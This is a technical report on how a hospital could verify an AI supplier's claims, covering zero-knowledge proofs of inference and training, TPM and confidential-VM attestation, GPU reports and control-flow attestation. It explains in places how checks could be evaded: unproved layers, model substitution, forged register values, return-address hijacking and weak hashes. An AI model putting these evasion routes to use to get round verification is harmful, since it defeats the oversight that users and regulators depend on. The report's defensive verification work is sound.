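Gailly and colleagues' DeepProve, accepted by the CCS security conference in 2026, avoids most of this repetition by certifying the finished answer. This takes less computation than reproducing the model's token-by-token loop in a circuit, because a transformer can read a completed text in one pass and compute its top-ranked next token at every position. A circuit that reproduced the loop would either grow with the square of the answer's length or have to simulate a computer's memory. At the reported speeds, proving a 300-token answer takes under two minutes for GPT-2 and about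 three and a half for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raises the throughput to 1,855 tokens a minute.

In their August 2026 preprint on OpenLLM, Yang and colleagues build a separate proof for each type of operation and combine these to suit the model's architecture. They report that their proofs are smaller and take less computation to verify than those of earlier systems. An auditor who has reviewed a component for one model could perhaps reuse that review for other models.

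*NANOZK*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, splits the model by layer so that different machines can prove different layers at the same time. Its abstract reports 43 seconds to generate proofs on "GPT-2 scale transformers", but according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review of the published numbers by the technology firm noze, that is roughly the time for one feed-forward component, and most of it is setup. *NANOZK* measures complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token. For GPT-2's width of 768, it projects about 68 seconds per layer, or nearly fourteen minutes for the model's twelve layers in sequence.

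*NANOZK* also offers a way to select the most influential layers to prove when proving all of them is impractical. The hospital should probably refuse this, because if layer 5 has no proof, the supplier can feed layer 6 any numbers it likes, and the proofs no longer tie the answer to the prompt. According to noze, the paper accepts that full soundness requires checking every layer.

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a 2024 system called zkLLM could already prove a single pass through a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes. In August 2026 Attestable, an Israeli start-up, published benchmarks for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* says that three mathematicians founded the company in 2025. The company said in its launch post that practical zero-knowledge proofs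 had been considered impossible and that it had solved the problem. Its technical post is more modest, labelling the benchmarks "alpha results" and giving a context limit (the most text the model handles at once) of about 16,000 tokens. The post is also inconsistent about which operations use floating-point numbers and which use integers.

noze points out that the company had not named its proof system or published the total time per proof, the memory required, or the parameters needed to judge soundness. In November, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reported that Attestable's code was still unpublished, so outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks.

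FlashProve is easier to examine because its code is public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as joint work with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters to process each token. The prover fits on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) for AI work, because it streams the weights through in layer-sized pieces. Anthropic says that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, which would take about nine seconds at FlashProve's throughput.

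| System | Model and hardware | Proving speed | Proof size and checking time | Publication and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | 174; 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s to check | Peer-reviewed paper; Gailly and colleagues |
| NANOZK | Components of a GPT-2-sized model | 43 s per proof, with setup | 6.9 KB; 23 ms | Conference paper; *NANOZK* and noze |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB; 157 to 648 ms | Company blog post; noze |
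| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 and 24 processor cores | About 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB; 17 to 21 s | Company technical report and open code; Infobae |

FlashProve also addresses the concern about flawed circuits and verifiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes two verifiers. The team wrote one in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow and serves as a reference. The fast C++ verifier for everyday use has no such proof, though the two agreed on every test proof.

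Someone still has to check that the Lean statements match the paper and the running code, and Anthropic does not promise that they do. The prover has not been formally verified either. This matters less to the hospital, because a prover bug could leak weights or make honest proofs fail but should not make a sound verifier accept a false proof.

### Why the speeds do not give a ranking

FlashProve is faster in the table, but its speeds are not directly comparable with DeepProve's, which are for much smaller models and count tokens that the model generated. FlashProve's main benchmark used a window of 1,024 tokens and checked only one generated token per request, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, an article for the technology site eWeek. Nearly all of its 110 tokens a second were therefore prompt tokens. The team also tried checking every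 token of the reply and measured no difference in speed, as one would expect if the prover processes the whole text in one pass either way.

Attestable and FlashProve used the same type of GPU. FlashProve handles more tokens a second (110, compared with 53 to 77 for Attestable), but each token involves only 17 billion parameters. If Gemma 4 31B, the model in Attestable's test, uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token, Attestable's rate comes to between 1,600 and 2,400 billion parameter-uses a second. FlashProve's rate, about 1,900 billion, falls within that range, so neither is ahead on this rough measure.

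Speed also depends on sequence length. Attestable reached 77 tokens a second on four sequences of 4,000 tokens and 53 on a single sequence of 16,000. The total number of tokens is the same, but attention compares each token with those before it, so longer sequences require more computation per token.

Attestable's proofs are also much faster to check, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from better engineering. In many proof systems, the verifier inspects randomly chosen positions. Inspecting fewer positions makes proofs smaller and faster to check, but easier to forge. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, or roughly a 1 in 2^100 chance of a successful forgery, but has not published the settings needed to confirm it.

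Ratios between proving and ordinary running have similar problems. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) reported that proving was still thousands of times slower than plain inference. Anthropic measured an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, and 94 times under the heaviest load, compared with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. These lower figures may not reflect a big improvement, because the comparison is with vLLM processing prompts, which takes less time per token than writing answers. Some published ratios also don't match their own timings. noze found a preprint that reports an increase on the order of 1,000 times directly after giving times of 0.6 and 0.008 seconds, whose ratio is 75.

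### What the supplier would have to change

To prove every answer with FlashProve, the supplier would need roughly 70 to 95 GPUs for each one that now serves the hospital. The hospital would need much less hardware to check the proofs. At 21 seconds per check, a single processor thread could verify about 4,000 answers a day. The hospital would download a 6.5 MB commitment once and then one proof per answer, which comes to 77 gigabytes of proofs for those 4,000 answers.

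FlashProve's restrictions may be a bigger obstacle than its price. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, perhaps 750 words, and a clinician who pastes in a patient's history will often exceed that. The supplier's model must be a mixture of experts, and its architecture becomes public, though the weights stay hidden. Infobae also reports Anthropic's warning that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk this version does not address.

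FlashProve proves an integer version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token, so a supplier has no random seed to manipulate. But in practice, the gap between the proved model and the served one is serious. The researchers compared 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's choices, and Ticong reports that none matched at every position. They scored these replies without running the full cryptographic check. The mismatches suggest that an honest supplier using ordinary serving software would fail an exact test almost every time, so they are not evidence of cheating.

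FlashProve has an alternative policy that accepts some tokens other than the top-scoring one. A tolerance wide enough to accept answers honestly computed in floating point would also let a dishonest supplier choose some of the words, and perhaps substitute a closely related model. Serving the integer model avoids this, but the supplier would have to give up random sampling and run its safety tests on the integer model.

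During a long contract, the supplier may have to repeat the preparation that commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and lasts for about 16 million requests. If the new commitment differs from the old one, the hospital will want proof that both commit to the same weights.

Some checks take less computation than zero-knowledge proofs but establish less. Pal and colleagues insert three secret test tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt and compare the model's outputs for those tokens with stored reference values. Normal variation between runs of the unmodified model changed the outputs by at most about 11 on their scale, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, so the method reliably detects a substituted model.

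It is much worse at detecting skipped work. A provider that ignores one randomly chosen token of a 100-token prompt still passes 97% of the time, because the dropped token will probably be a real token rather than a test token. Pal and colleagues also assume that the weights are public and that a trusted party built the reference values, and neither assumption suits a supplier whose main asset is its weights.

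### Proving a test score

Computing a benchmark score means running inference on each question and marking the answers, so the same proof methods can support the test clause. The supplier publishes the commitment c, and the regulator sets a test of n questions. For each question x_i, the supplier proves that the weights committed to in c produce answer y_i. It then proves that the marking program awards these answers a total of at least 0.95n. The statement being proved must specify n and the full list of questions; otherwise the supplier could leave out questions the model got wrong.

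The last proof, which covers the marking, is often unnecessary, because a regulator that is allowed to see the answers can check the n inference proofs and mark the answers itself. Marking needs a proof when the answers or the marking scheme must stay secret. If a second language model marks the answers, proving that it did so correctly could take as much computation as proving the answers.

Based on FlashProve's figures, a one-off test looks practical. A thousand questions, each filling the 1,024-token window, would take one H100 about two hours and forty minutes. The regulator would receive 19 gigabytes of proofs and could check them one after another on 24 threads in under five hours. These estimates are extrapolated from single requests and don't cover many tests a regulator would care about, such as those in which a model reads long documents or uses software tools over many steps.

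Actual demonstrations have used far smaller models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues built a general method for generating proofs about the evaluation of a model supplied in a standard file format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe demonstrations on image networks, older text networks and small transformers, and put the largest at 250,000 parameters. Llama 4 Maverick has more than a million times as many parameters.

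ZKMLOps, a framework by Scaramuzza and colleagues, gives auditors a repeatable procedure and a record of who decided what. An engineer and a software architect first write down the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life it concerns, the artefact to examine and the proof protocol to use. The software then ties the proof to specific stored files and runs the chosen proof system.

They tested it with two proof systems on models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, a small image-recognition network. The framework's overhead stayed stable as the models grew and became negligible compared with the overhead of proving. One of the systems uses Groth16, so a regulator who changes the test may have to arrange another setup ceremony.

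Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits. In other settings, they see a role for methods that need less computation, such as running the test in a TEE or proving a random sample. The overhead figures support this, since a supplier might accept a 70-fold overhead for an afternoon of testing but not for every question a clinician asks.

The two clauses are more useful together. A valid identity proof shows that the same committed model is still producing the answers, but not that anyone has tested it. A valid test proof may concern a model that the supplier never deploys. If both proofs refer to the same commitment c, the hospital knows that the answers came from the tested model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, highlights this application. Participants considered it technically tractable and commercially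 useful, partly because developers themselves want to detect tampering by insiders.

### Proofs about training

None of the supplier's clauses covers training, but some regulation does. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and regulators have to rely on developers to report their own totals. A proof of training would show that the declared procedure, applied to committed data and starting weights, produced the final weights.

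Existing systems can prove very little of the training process. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which takes about 250 seconds on an A100 (the H100's predecessor) to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a million steps would take about eight years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimated that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

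Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only what an auditor asks about:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, its GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device belonging to the auditor separately hashes the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries. The developer reruns the step from stored weights and proves, using a zkVM, that the entries match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

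Without the auditor's device, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The scheme therefore depends on hardware on the developer's network as well as mathematics, and that hardware cannot monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine.

The scheme can't use the random-vector test for matrix products because it checks the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The two sides of the random-vector test add numbers in different orders, so a correct product could fail.

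The auditor therefore samples individual entries and the zkVM recomputes each one. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of entries is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of missing it is about 63%. It isn't obvious what a developer could gain from so small a change, but someone would have to study that before a regulator relied on these numbers.

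The headline figure is a "single-digit-percent" overhead, and the itemised estimate is about 2 to 10% of a $100 million training run. Making the GPUs give bit-for-bit repeatable results accounts for the largest part. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, and they assume the same range holds for a 405-billion-parameter model on a cluster of thousands. They expect hashing to add 0.5 to 1.5% with unoptimised software. One common way of splitting a model across GPUs would add more overhead until somebody writes a new communication routine for it.

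This overhead differs so much from Baker and colleagues' figure of 500,000 mainly because it excludes producing the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of one complete training step requires about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, which would take about seven hours at their assumed speed of 10^9 constraints a second on 1,024 GPUs. They still expect total verification to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget, but only because the auditor would challenge few steps in full and check small parts of others.

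Most of the system does not exist. The proposal lists thirteen open problems and ranks one as the riskiest, which is to produce a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how to adjust the weights) in native floating-point arithmetic for a full language model. Nobody has done this. The proposal sets a first target of a million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force a redesign of the protocol. The scheme also omits reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, the type that FlashProve requires. The proposal's estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept, which would mean mid-2029, depends on several research communities making coordinated progress on the open problems.

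*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) offers a more cautious way to judge such forecasts. Its taxonomy rates twenty ways of governing AI systems in use on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means the technical basis exists but needs integration or scaling up, which Ansari expects to take two to three years. "Requires R&D" means key components are missing, for which he allows five to ten years. Where sources disagree, he takes the more conservative view.

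The taxonomy dates from September 2026, two months before FlashProve. By its definitions, proving inference now seems near-term, since a working prototype runs on a very large model and mostly needs longer contexts and lower costs. Training still lacks a proof of backpropagation, so the same definitions suggest that proving it is five to ten years away, not three.

Ansari also found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the system itself. A better prover would not change much, because such a state could not forge a sound proof but could interfere with the people who review the circuit or the device on the network. If the hospital's supplier adopted FlashProve, it would have to maintain the code itself. Anthropic's repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact, and the company has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

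## How hardware measures a configuration and signs the result

Attestation takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the hardware records which software a machine loaded and does not check what the software calculates. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an overhead of about 1 to 3% for language models on well-configured machines. However, attestation only provides evidence about the machine's state, so anyone checking a compliance claim has to infer from that state how the model's answers were produced.

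### A chain of hashes from power-on

A machine can't check the first code it runs, because no earlier code exists to check it. The verifier has to trust that starting point, called the **root of trust**, which the manufacturer usually builds into a chip. According to *Measured Boot*, a page from the open-source firmware project coreboot, the root takes the first measurement before it hands over control. Each later stage likewise hashes the next program and records the hash before running it, so no program can prevent its own hash from being recorded.

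The hashes go into a register that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. Ordinary servers keep such registers in a separate security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* gives the rule for extending one. If m(i) is the hash of the i-th component and R(0) is zero, then

R(i) = H(R(i − 1) || m(i)),

where H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end.

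A toy version shows the effect. Let H multiply the old register by 10, add the new measurement and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose the firmware's hash is 12, the operating system's is 45 and the inference server's is 78. (The inference server is the program that runs the model.) Then

- R(1) = 10 × 0 + 12 = 12
- R(2) = 10 × 12 + 45 = 165 = 64
- R(3) = 10 × 64 + 78 = 718 = 11

and the verifier expects 11. If the supplier alters the operating system so that its hash becomes 46, the register ends at 21. If the machine loads the original three components but starts the inference server before the operating system, it ends at 5. 3mdeb (2020), a firmware company, makes the same point about real registers: anyone recomputing the value has to supply the hashes in their original order.

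The toy hash would not stop a supplier from cheating. After loading the altered operating system, it could record a made-up measurement of 68 for the next component, and the register would return to 11. With a real hash such as SHA-384, finding a measurement that produces a chosen result is computationally infeasible.

A component changes the register only if some code hashes it. If the inference server doesn't measure its plug-ins, it can load one that copies prompts to a file, and the register will stay at 11.

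A dishonest component can also record a false hash for the next one. The altered operating system could load a different inference server and still record 78. But its own hash, 46, is already in the register, so the final value is 21 and the verifier rejects it. The verifier therefore has to establish that each hash is true in order. If the root is sound, 12 is the firmware's true hash. If firmware with that hash is known to measure honestly, 45 is the operating system's true hash, and so on. If a flaw lets an attacker take over a genuine operating system before it measures the inference server, the verifier can't trust that measurement or any later one.

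The verifier can tell from a final value of 21 that something differs, but not what, so machines keep a log of the individual measurements. The verifier doesn't have to trust the log, because the verifier can replay the entries through the rule and compare the result with the signed register, as Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* explains. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists 136 entries from a single start of an ordinary Ubuntu machine. Logs include settings as well as programs, since one option can make a safe program unsafe. For example, systemd's boot loader for Linux measures its own configuration file and any kernel command line that the user specified.

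### Measuring a confidential virtual machine

The supplier's server probably runs in a cloud company's data centre, under a host operating system and a hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). A **confidential virtual machine** is a TEE that contains a whole operating system and isolates it from that host software. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), puts the host's software, its BIOS, attached devices and the platform's administrator outside the trust boundary. The chain of hashes that matters to the hospital therefore begins in the processor and excludes the server's ordinary firmware.

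On an Intel machine, the process has five steps:

1. A loader checks the signature on the TDX module, the software that manages confidential virtual machines, and records the module's hash and security version in hardware registers.
2. The host supplies the virtual machine's initial contents, and the TDX module measures them. This launch measurement is called MRTD.
3. The virtual machine starts, and its firmware and operating system extend four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, by the rule above.
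4. Software inside the virtual machine asks the TDX module for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own data to go in it.
5. An Intel program called the quoting enclave, which runs on the host but outside the virtual machine, signs the report. Intel calls the signed version a quote.

The contents of the run-time registers depend on who built the virtual machine's image. In *Attestation Report*, a guide from the confidential-computing company enclaive, RTMR1 holds measurements of the kernel, its boot parameters and the initial file system. Phala, a cloud provider, puts only the kernel's measurement in RTMR1, the other two in RTMR2 and the application's in RTMR3. A verifier that doesn't know which scheme an image follows can't interpret the registers, even if every signature is valid.

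AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. The host adds memory pages one at a time, and firmware on the processor updates a launch digest with each. Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing software company, writes the update as `LD := Hash(LD || Page || Page Metadata)`, the boot rule applied to memory pages. The digest is final once the host declares the launch finished. SEV-SNP has no counterpart to Intel's run-time registers, so image builders try to make the launch digest cover more. One way is to put the expected hash of a large file into something the digest already covers, such as the kernel command line, and have the measured code stop the launch if the file doesn't match.

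The report also contains the security settings, and a verifier that compares only the digest can miss an unsafe one. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), each virtual machine has a policy that stays fixed for its lifetime. One bit of the policy allows or forbids debugging, which includes firmware commands that decrypt and encrypt the virtual machine's memory. Two virtual machines could therefore have the same launch digest even though the host can read the prompts in one of them. Another bit allows a migration agent, a second virtual machine that helps move the first one between servers. AMD counts this agent as part of what the verifier has to trust and advises checking its report too.

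The virtual machine can request a new report at any time, but the hardware doesn't measure the memory again, so the launch digest in a report signed on day 30 still describes the launch. The software beneath the virtual machine may have changed since then. AMD's firmware can be replaced without stopping the virtual machines, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes run-time updates to Intel's module.

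### The guest data field

Both designs have a 64-byte field that the software inside the virtual machine, known as the guest, can fill with any data. The hardware signs the field's contents without interpreting them. According to AMD, a valid signature proves that the data came from the guest described in the rest of the report. The guest can put a verifier's nonce, a public key or a hash of a longer document in the field.

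Whether the field's contents are true depends on the measured code. If that code requests a report only after hashing a file, the field is good evidence about the file. But if anyone who logs in to the virtual machine can request a report with data of their choice, the field shows only that someone inside the machine supplied the data.

AMD's report also has a smaller field that the *host* fills at launch. In Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, it contains the hash of a policy for the software that will run in the virtual machine. The host could put any value there, so the verifier has to compare the value with the hash of the policy it expects, and the measured code has to enforce that policy.

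### The GPU's separate report

The processor's report doesn't include a measurement of the firmware of the GPU, which does nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, used patents, open driver code and intercepted messages to piece together how Nvidia's H100 handles this measurement, because Nvidia has published few technical details.

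Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, small processors on the GPU load firmware in sequence and check Nvidia's signature on it. The GPU then derives a second key, the attestation key, from its secret and some of the firmware measurements, so different firmware should produce a different attestation key. The GPU uses the identity key to certify the attestation key.

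When a verifier sends a nonce, the GPU uses this second key to sign a report. The report contains 64 measurement records, most of them presumably hashes of firmware and settings, and a block that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier fetches the reference values for those versions from Nvidia and compares them with the records. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the two version numbers, whether the measurements matched and whether the nonce matched.

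It is hard to learn more than that from a match, because Nvidia's reference files give many of the records only generic numbered names. One developer asked on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia ships some of the GPU's firmware with the driver, which is an ordinary program in the virtual machine. The "driver" records may therefore describe that firmware and not the program.

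The driver sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* calls the driver the root of trust for attesting the GPU and recommends Secure Boot, which lets the virtual machine load only drivers with an accepted signature. Measured boot records what ran but doesn't block unapproved software. The hospital should check that the processor's measurements cover the driver or the rule that restricts which drivers can load.

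### Combining the two reports

A service run by Intel collects separate evidence for the virtual machine and the GPU. It verifies the virtual machine's evidence, called a TDX quote, and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia. But two valid reports don't necessarily describe the same system. A supplier could send a TDX quote from machine A and a GPU report from machine B, and both signatures would verify even if machine A used an unprotected GPU.

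The guest data field can link the processor's report to the GPU's. In the virtual machines that Secret Network, a blockchain project, offers for confidential workloads, this field contains the nonce from the GPU's report and a fingerprint of the machine's web certificate. The processor signs the field, so the verifier can check that the same nonce appears in both reports. A draft at the IETF, the standards body behind the RATS architecture, defines a single result format for a TDX virtual machine and one or more Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The format is meant for relying parties that require cryptographic proof that the parts are bound together before releasing secrets.

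A matching nonce links the virtual machine to that GPU report, but it doesn't show that the GPU is processing the hospital's prompts. For that, the verifier relies on the measured driver to request the report from the same GPU that it sends the work to. The verifier also has to count the reports, because a large model may run on eight GPUs and each produces its own report.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to the running application. The system first submits the processor and GPU reports to an attestation service, which also runs in a TEE. If both reports satisfy the user's policy, the service issues a signing key to a module in the virtual machine's kernel. The module hashes the running machine-learning application and signs the hash. The service checks the signed hash before sending the application any decryption keys. Measurements taken at boot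 cover the kernel module, so the verifier has a reason to trust the module's signature.

### What the reports cover

For the hospital's system, the combined evidence covers the following:

| Item | In the signed reports? | What measured code could add |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code of the virtual machine | Yes, as the launch measurement | Nothing needed |
| Kernel, settings and applications loaded afterwards | Only if earlier code measured them or the launch digest fixes their hashes | A hash of each one before it runs |
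| Versions of the processor's security firmware and the GPU's firmware | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Security settings, such as debugging and the GPU's confidential mode | Yes | A refusal to start if a setting is wrong |
| Model weights loaded later | No | A hash that the loader computes |
| Prompts and answers | No | A hash or signature for each exchange |
| Behaviour while running | No | A partial trace of the program's path |
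| Flaws in the measured software | No | Nothing; people have to review the software |
| Devices outside the TEE | No | A list of the devices that the code can detect |

The table is relevant to three of the supplier's clauses. The filter G is a program, so the image builder can include it in what the hardware measures. The identity clause requires a measurement of the weights, which a supplier usually stores in a separate file. For the closure clause, code inside the virtual machine can list the network cards it detects, but it may not detect a device attached elsewhere on the host.

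The settings row also has a limit, because a report may show that the GPU's confidential mode is on without showing how well that mode protects data. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's 16-megabyte block of control registers in this mode, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, as they should if a firewall hides them. But 1,042 positions returned other values, and Nvidia has not publicly documented what most of the registers do. The researchers also found that some commands between the driver and the GPU travel with unencrypted labels, so the host can see which kinds of operation are running and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop the commands. A GPU with this weakness would pass attestation as long as its firmware matched Nvidia's reference values.

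### Putting the weights into the report

Measured code can add the weights as follows:

1. The inference server's loader copies the weight file W into protected memory and hashes the bytes as it copies them.
2. It combines the result h(W) with the verifier's nonce n to get D = H(n || h(W)).
3. It requests a report with D in the guest data field.
4. The supplier sends the verifier the report and h(W), and the verifier recomputes D.

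The loader has to compute the hash from the copy it will use. If it hashed the file on the host's disk and then read the file again, the host could swap the file in between.

The supplier could also give the loader r, the secret random number used to make its published commitment c. The loader would then compute Commit(W; r), check that it equals c and put c in the report instead of h(W). This would connect the report to a zero-knowledge proof of the test score that refers to the same c. It would work only if the server loads the same version of the weights that the proof covers. For example, if the proof covers the quantised weights, the server must load those.

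On an Intel machine, the loader can extend RTMR3 with h(W) instead of using the guest data field. If the server later loads another model and records it, no software can remove either entry from the register's history. With the guest data field, an attacker who has taken over the server could request a new report that contains the old h(W). Neither method detects a second model that the server loads without hashing, so a reviewer has to look for any command that replaces the weights or adds to them while the server runs.

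### The same code can do different things

A matching hash identifies the inference server but doesn't show what it will do, so someone has to have read its source code. Imamura warns about the same problem with proprietary audit programs.

Even well-known software may allow more than the hospital expects. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud applications, can run a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with root powers and access to sensitive data. No unapproved program has to start, so the launch measurement does not change. Their system gives the decryption keys only to the attested application and turns off the kernel's functions for dumping memory.

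Attackers can also make approved code misbehave. When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, the location where the processor continues after the function ends. If the function writes too much data into a fixed-size space, it can overwrite that address. An attacker who controls the data can then run the program's existing instructions in an unintended order. The instructions themselves haven't changed, so a fresh hash of the program would still match the reference value.

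### Checking the path a program took

**Control-flow attestation** can detect this kind of attack. Before deployment, the verifier builds a graph of the program in which each node is a block of instructions and each arrow is a permitted move from one block to another. Tracing code records the blocks the program enters as it runs, and the verifier then checks that each move follows an arrow.

Researchers have developed this method for CPU programs since 2016, but inference mostly runs on GPUs, where thousands of threads run at once. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe *WarpGuard* as the first system to cover both CPUs and GPUs. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard records one entry per warp instead of one per thread, and when a warp's threads take different branches, it records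 each branch separately.

WarpGuard also checks how the CPU program starts each GPU program. For each place in the CPU code where a GPU program is started, a policy lists the GPU programs allowed and the permitted number of threads. Without the policy, an attacker could replace one approved GPU program with another and neither trace would look wrong. In the paper's example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a genuine model meant for another task, which rarely reports an obstacle.

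The design covers five kinds of attack, but the prototype does less:

| Attack | Check in the design | What the prototype did |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the CPU program | Compare its path with the CPU graph | Collected traces but did not check them |
| Redirect a GPU program | Compare its path with the GPU graph | Detected a known attack |
| Alter a GPU program before it loads | Compare its hash with the reference value | Computed the hash; no attack tested |
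| Substitute another approved GPU program | Compare it with the policy for that place in the code | Printed a summary for a person to inspect |
| Change the number of threads | Compare it with the same policy | Printed a summary for a person to inspect |

For the detected attack, Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published method of overwriting return addresses on a GPU. The program should have called a function that adds 1 to a number, but the overflow sent it into one that adds 10. Both functions belonged to the approved program, so checking that each block came from that program did not reveal the attack. The verifier detected it because the graph had no arrow from the end of the first function to the second.

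Lindenmeier and colleagues ran the system on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices, with eight image-processing models. Recording every block slowed inference by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Recording only the entry to each function reduced this to a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, but this works only if an attack shows up where one function passes control to another. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code. CPUs have hardware that records branches with under 5% overhead, but the researchers know of no public equivalent for GPUs.

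The verifier has to trust the operating system, the GPU driver and Nvidia's software for running GPU programs, any of which could falsify the traces. A hijacked GPU program might also falsify them, since they sit briefly in memory that it can reach. The method doesn't cover GPU programs that a framework such as PyTorch compiles while it runs, because no graph of them exists in advance.

The check on altered programs may be weaker than the paper claims. The paper's security argument depends on hashing every byte of the instructions, but the prototype hashes only each instruction's position and operation code. If that leaves out the constants, an attacker could change "add 1" to "add 10" without changing the hash. The prototype also uses FNV-1a, a hash function that doesn't resist deliberate collisions.

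The supplier would need to check whether WarpGuard can run alongside the GPU's own protection. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's profiling tool turns off its GPU tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data, and WarpGuard's tracing might be restricted in a similar way.

Even a perfect trace would add little evidence for the identity clause, because two models with the same architecture but different weights generally run the same GPU instructions in the same order, on different numbers. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data, so the hospital would still depend on the loader's hash to know which weights produced the answer.

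## Signing keys and appraisal policy: deciding whether to accept attestation evidence

The reports from the supplier's processor and GPU contain hashes, version numbers and settings, but no verdict. Someone has to decide which manufacturers' signatures to accept, how old the firmware may be and which hashes to expect. Two verifiers with different rules can reach opposite verdicts on the same genuine report. Anyone who has copied a chip's signing key can forge reports that pass under either set of rules. In 2025, researchers copied such a key with less than $1,000 of equipment.

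### Roles in the attestation architecture

The RATS architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9334, divides the decision among seven roles:

| Role | In the hospital's case | What the role contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The supplier's machine | Evidence: the signed reports |
| Endorser | Intel and Nvidia | Endorsements: signed statements about the hardware, such as certificates for its keys |
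| Reference value provider | Intel and Nvidia for firmware, the supplier for its own software | The values that the verifier should expect |
| Verifier owner | Whoever configures the verifier | The appraisal policy for evidence |
| Verifier | A service that the hospital trusts | The attestation result |
| Relying party owner | The hospital's security staff | A second policy, for results |
| Relying party | The hospital's records system | The decision to send patient data |

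The verifier uses the endorsements to check the signatures on the evidence. It then compares the evidence with the reference values under its policy and signs a result, which may be a yes or no, or a list of findings. The hospital's system applies the second policy to that result. The hospital might accept a result for a trial with invented patients but require more before it sends real records. Until a result satisfies the second policy, the system treats the machine as non-compliant.

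*Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft that updates the architecture, groups evidence with endorsements because both describe the machine's actual state, so each item in them has one value. Reference values describe states that somebody wants or wants to avoid, so an item can have a set of them. The policy determines how the values are compared. The supplier or the manufacturer may suggest a method, but the verifier's owner decides, so the hospital can ignore a policy that the supplier sends with its evidence.

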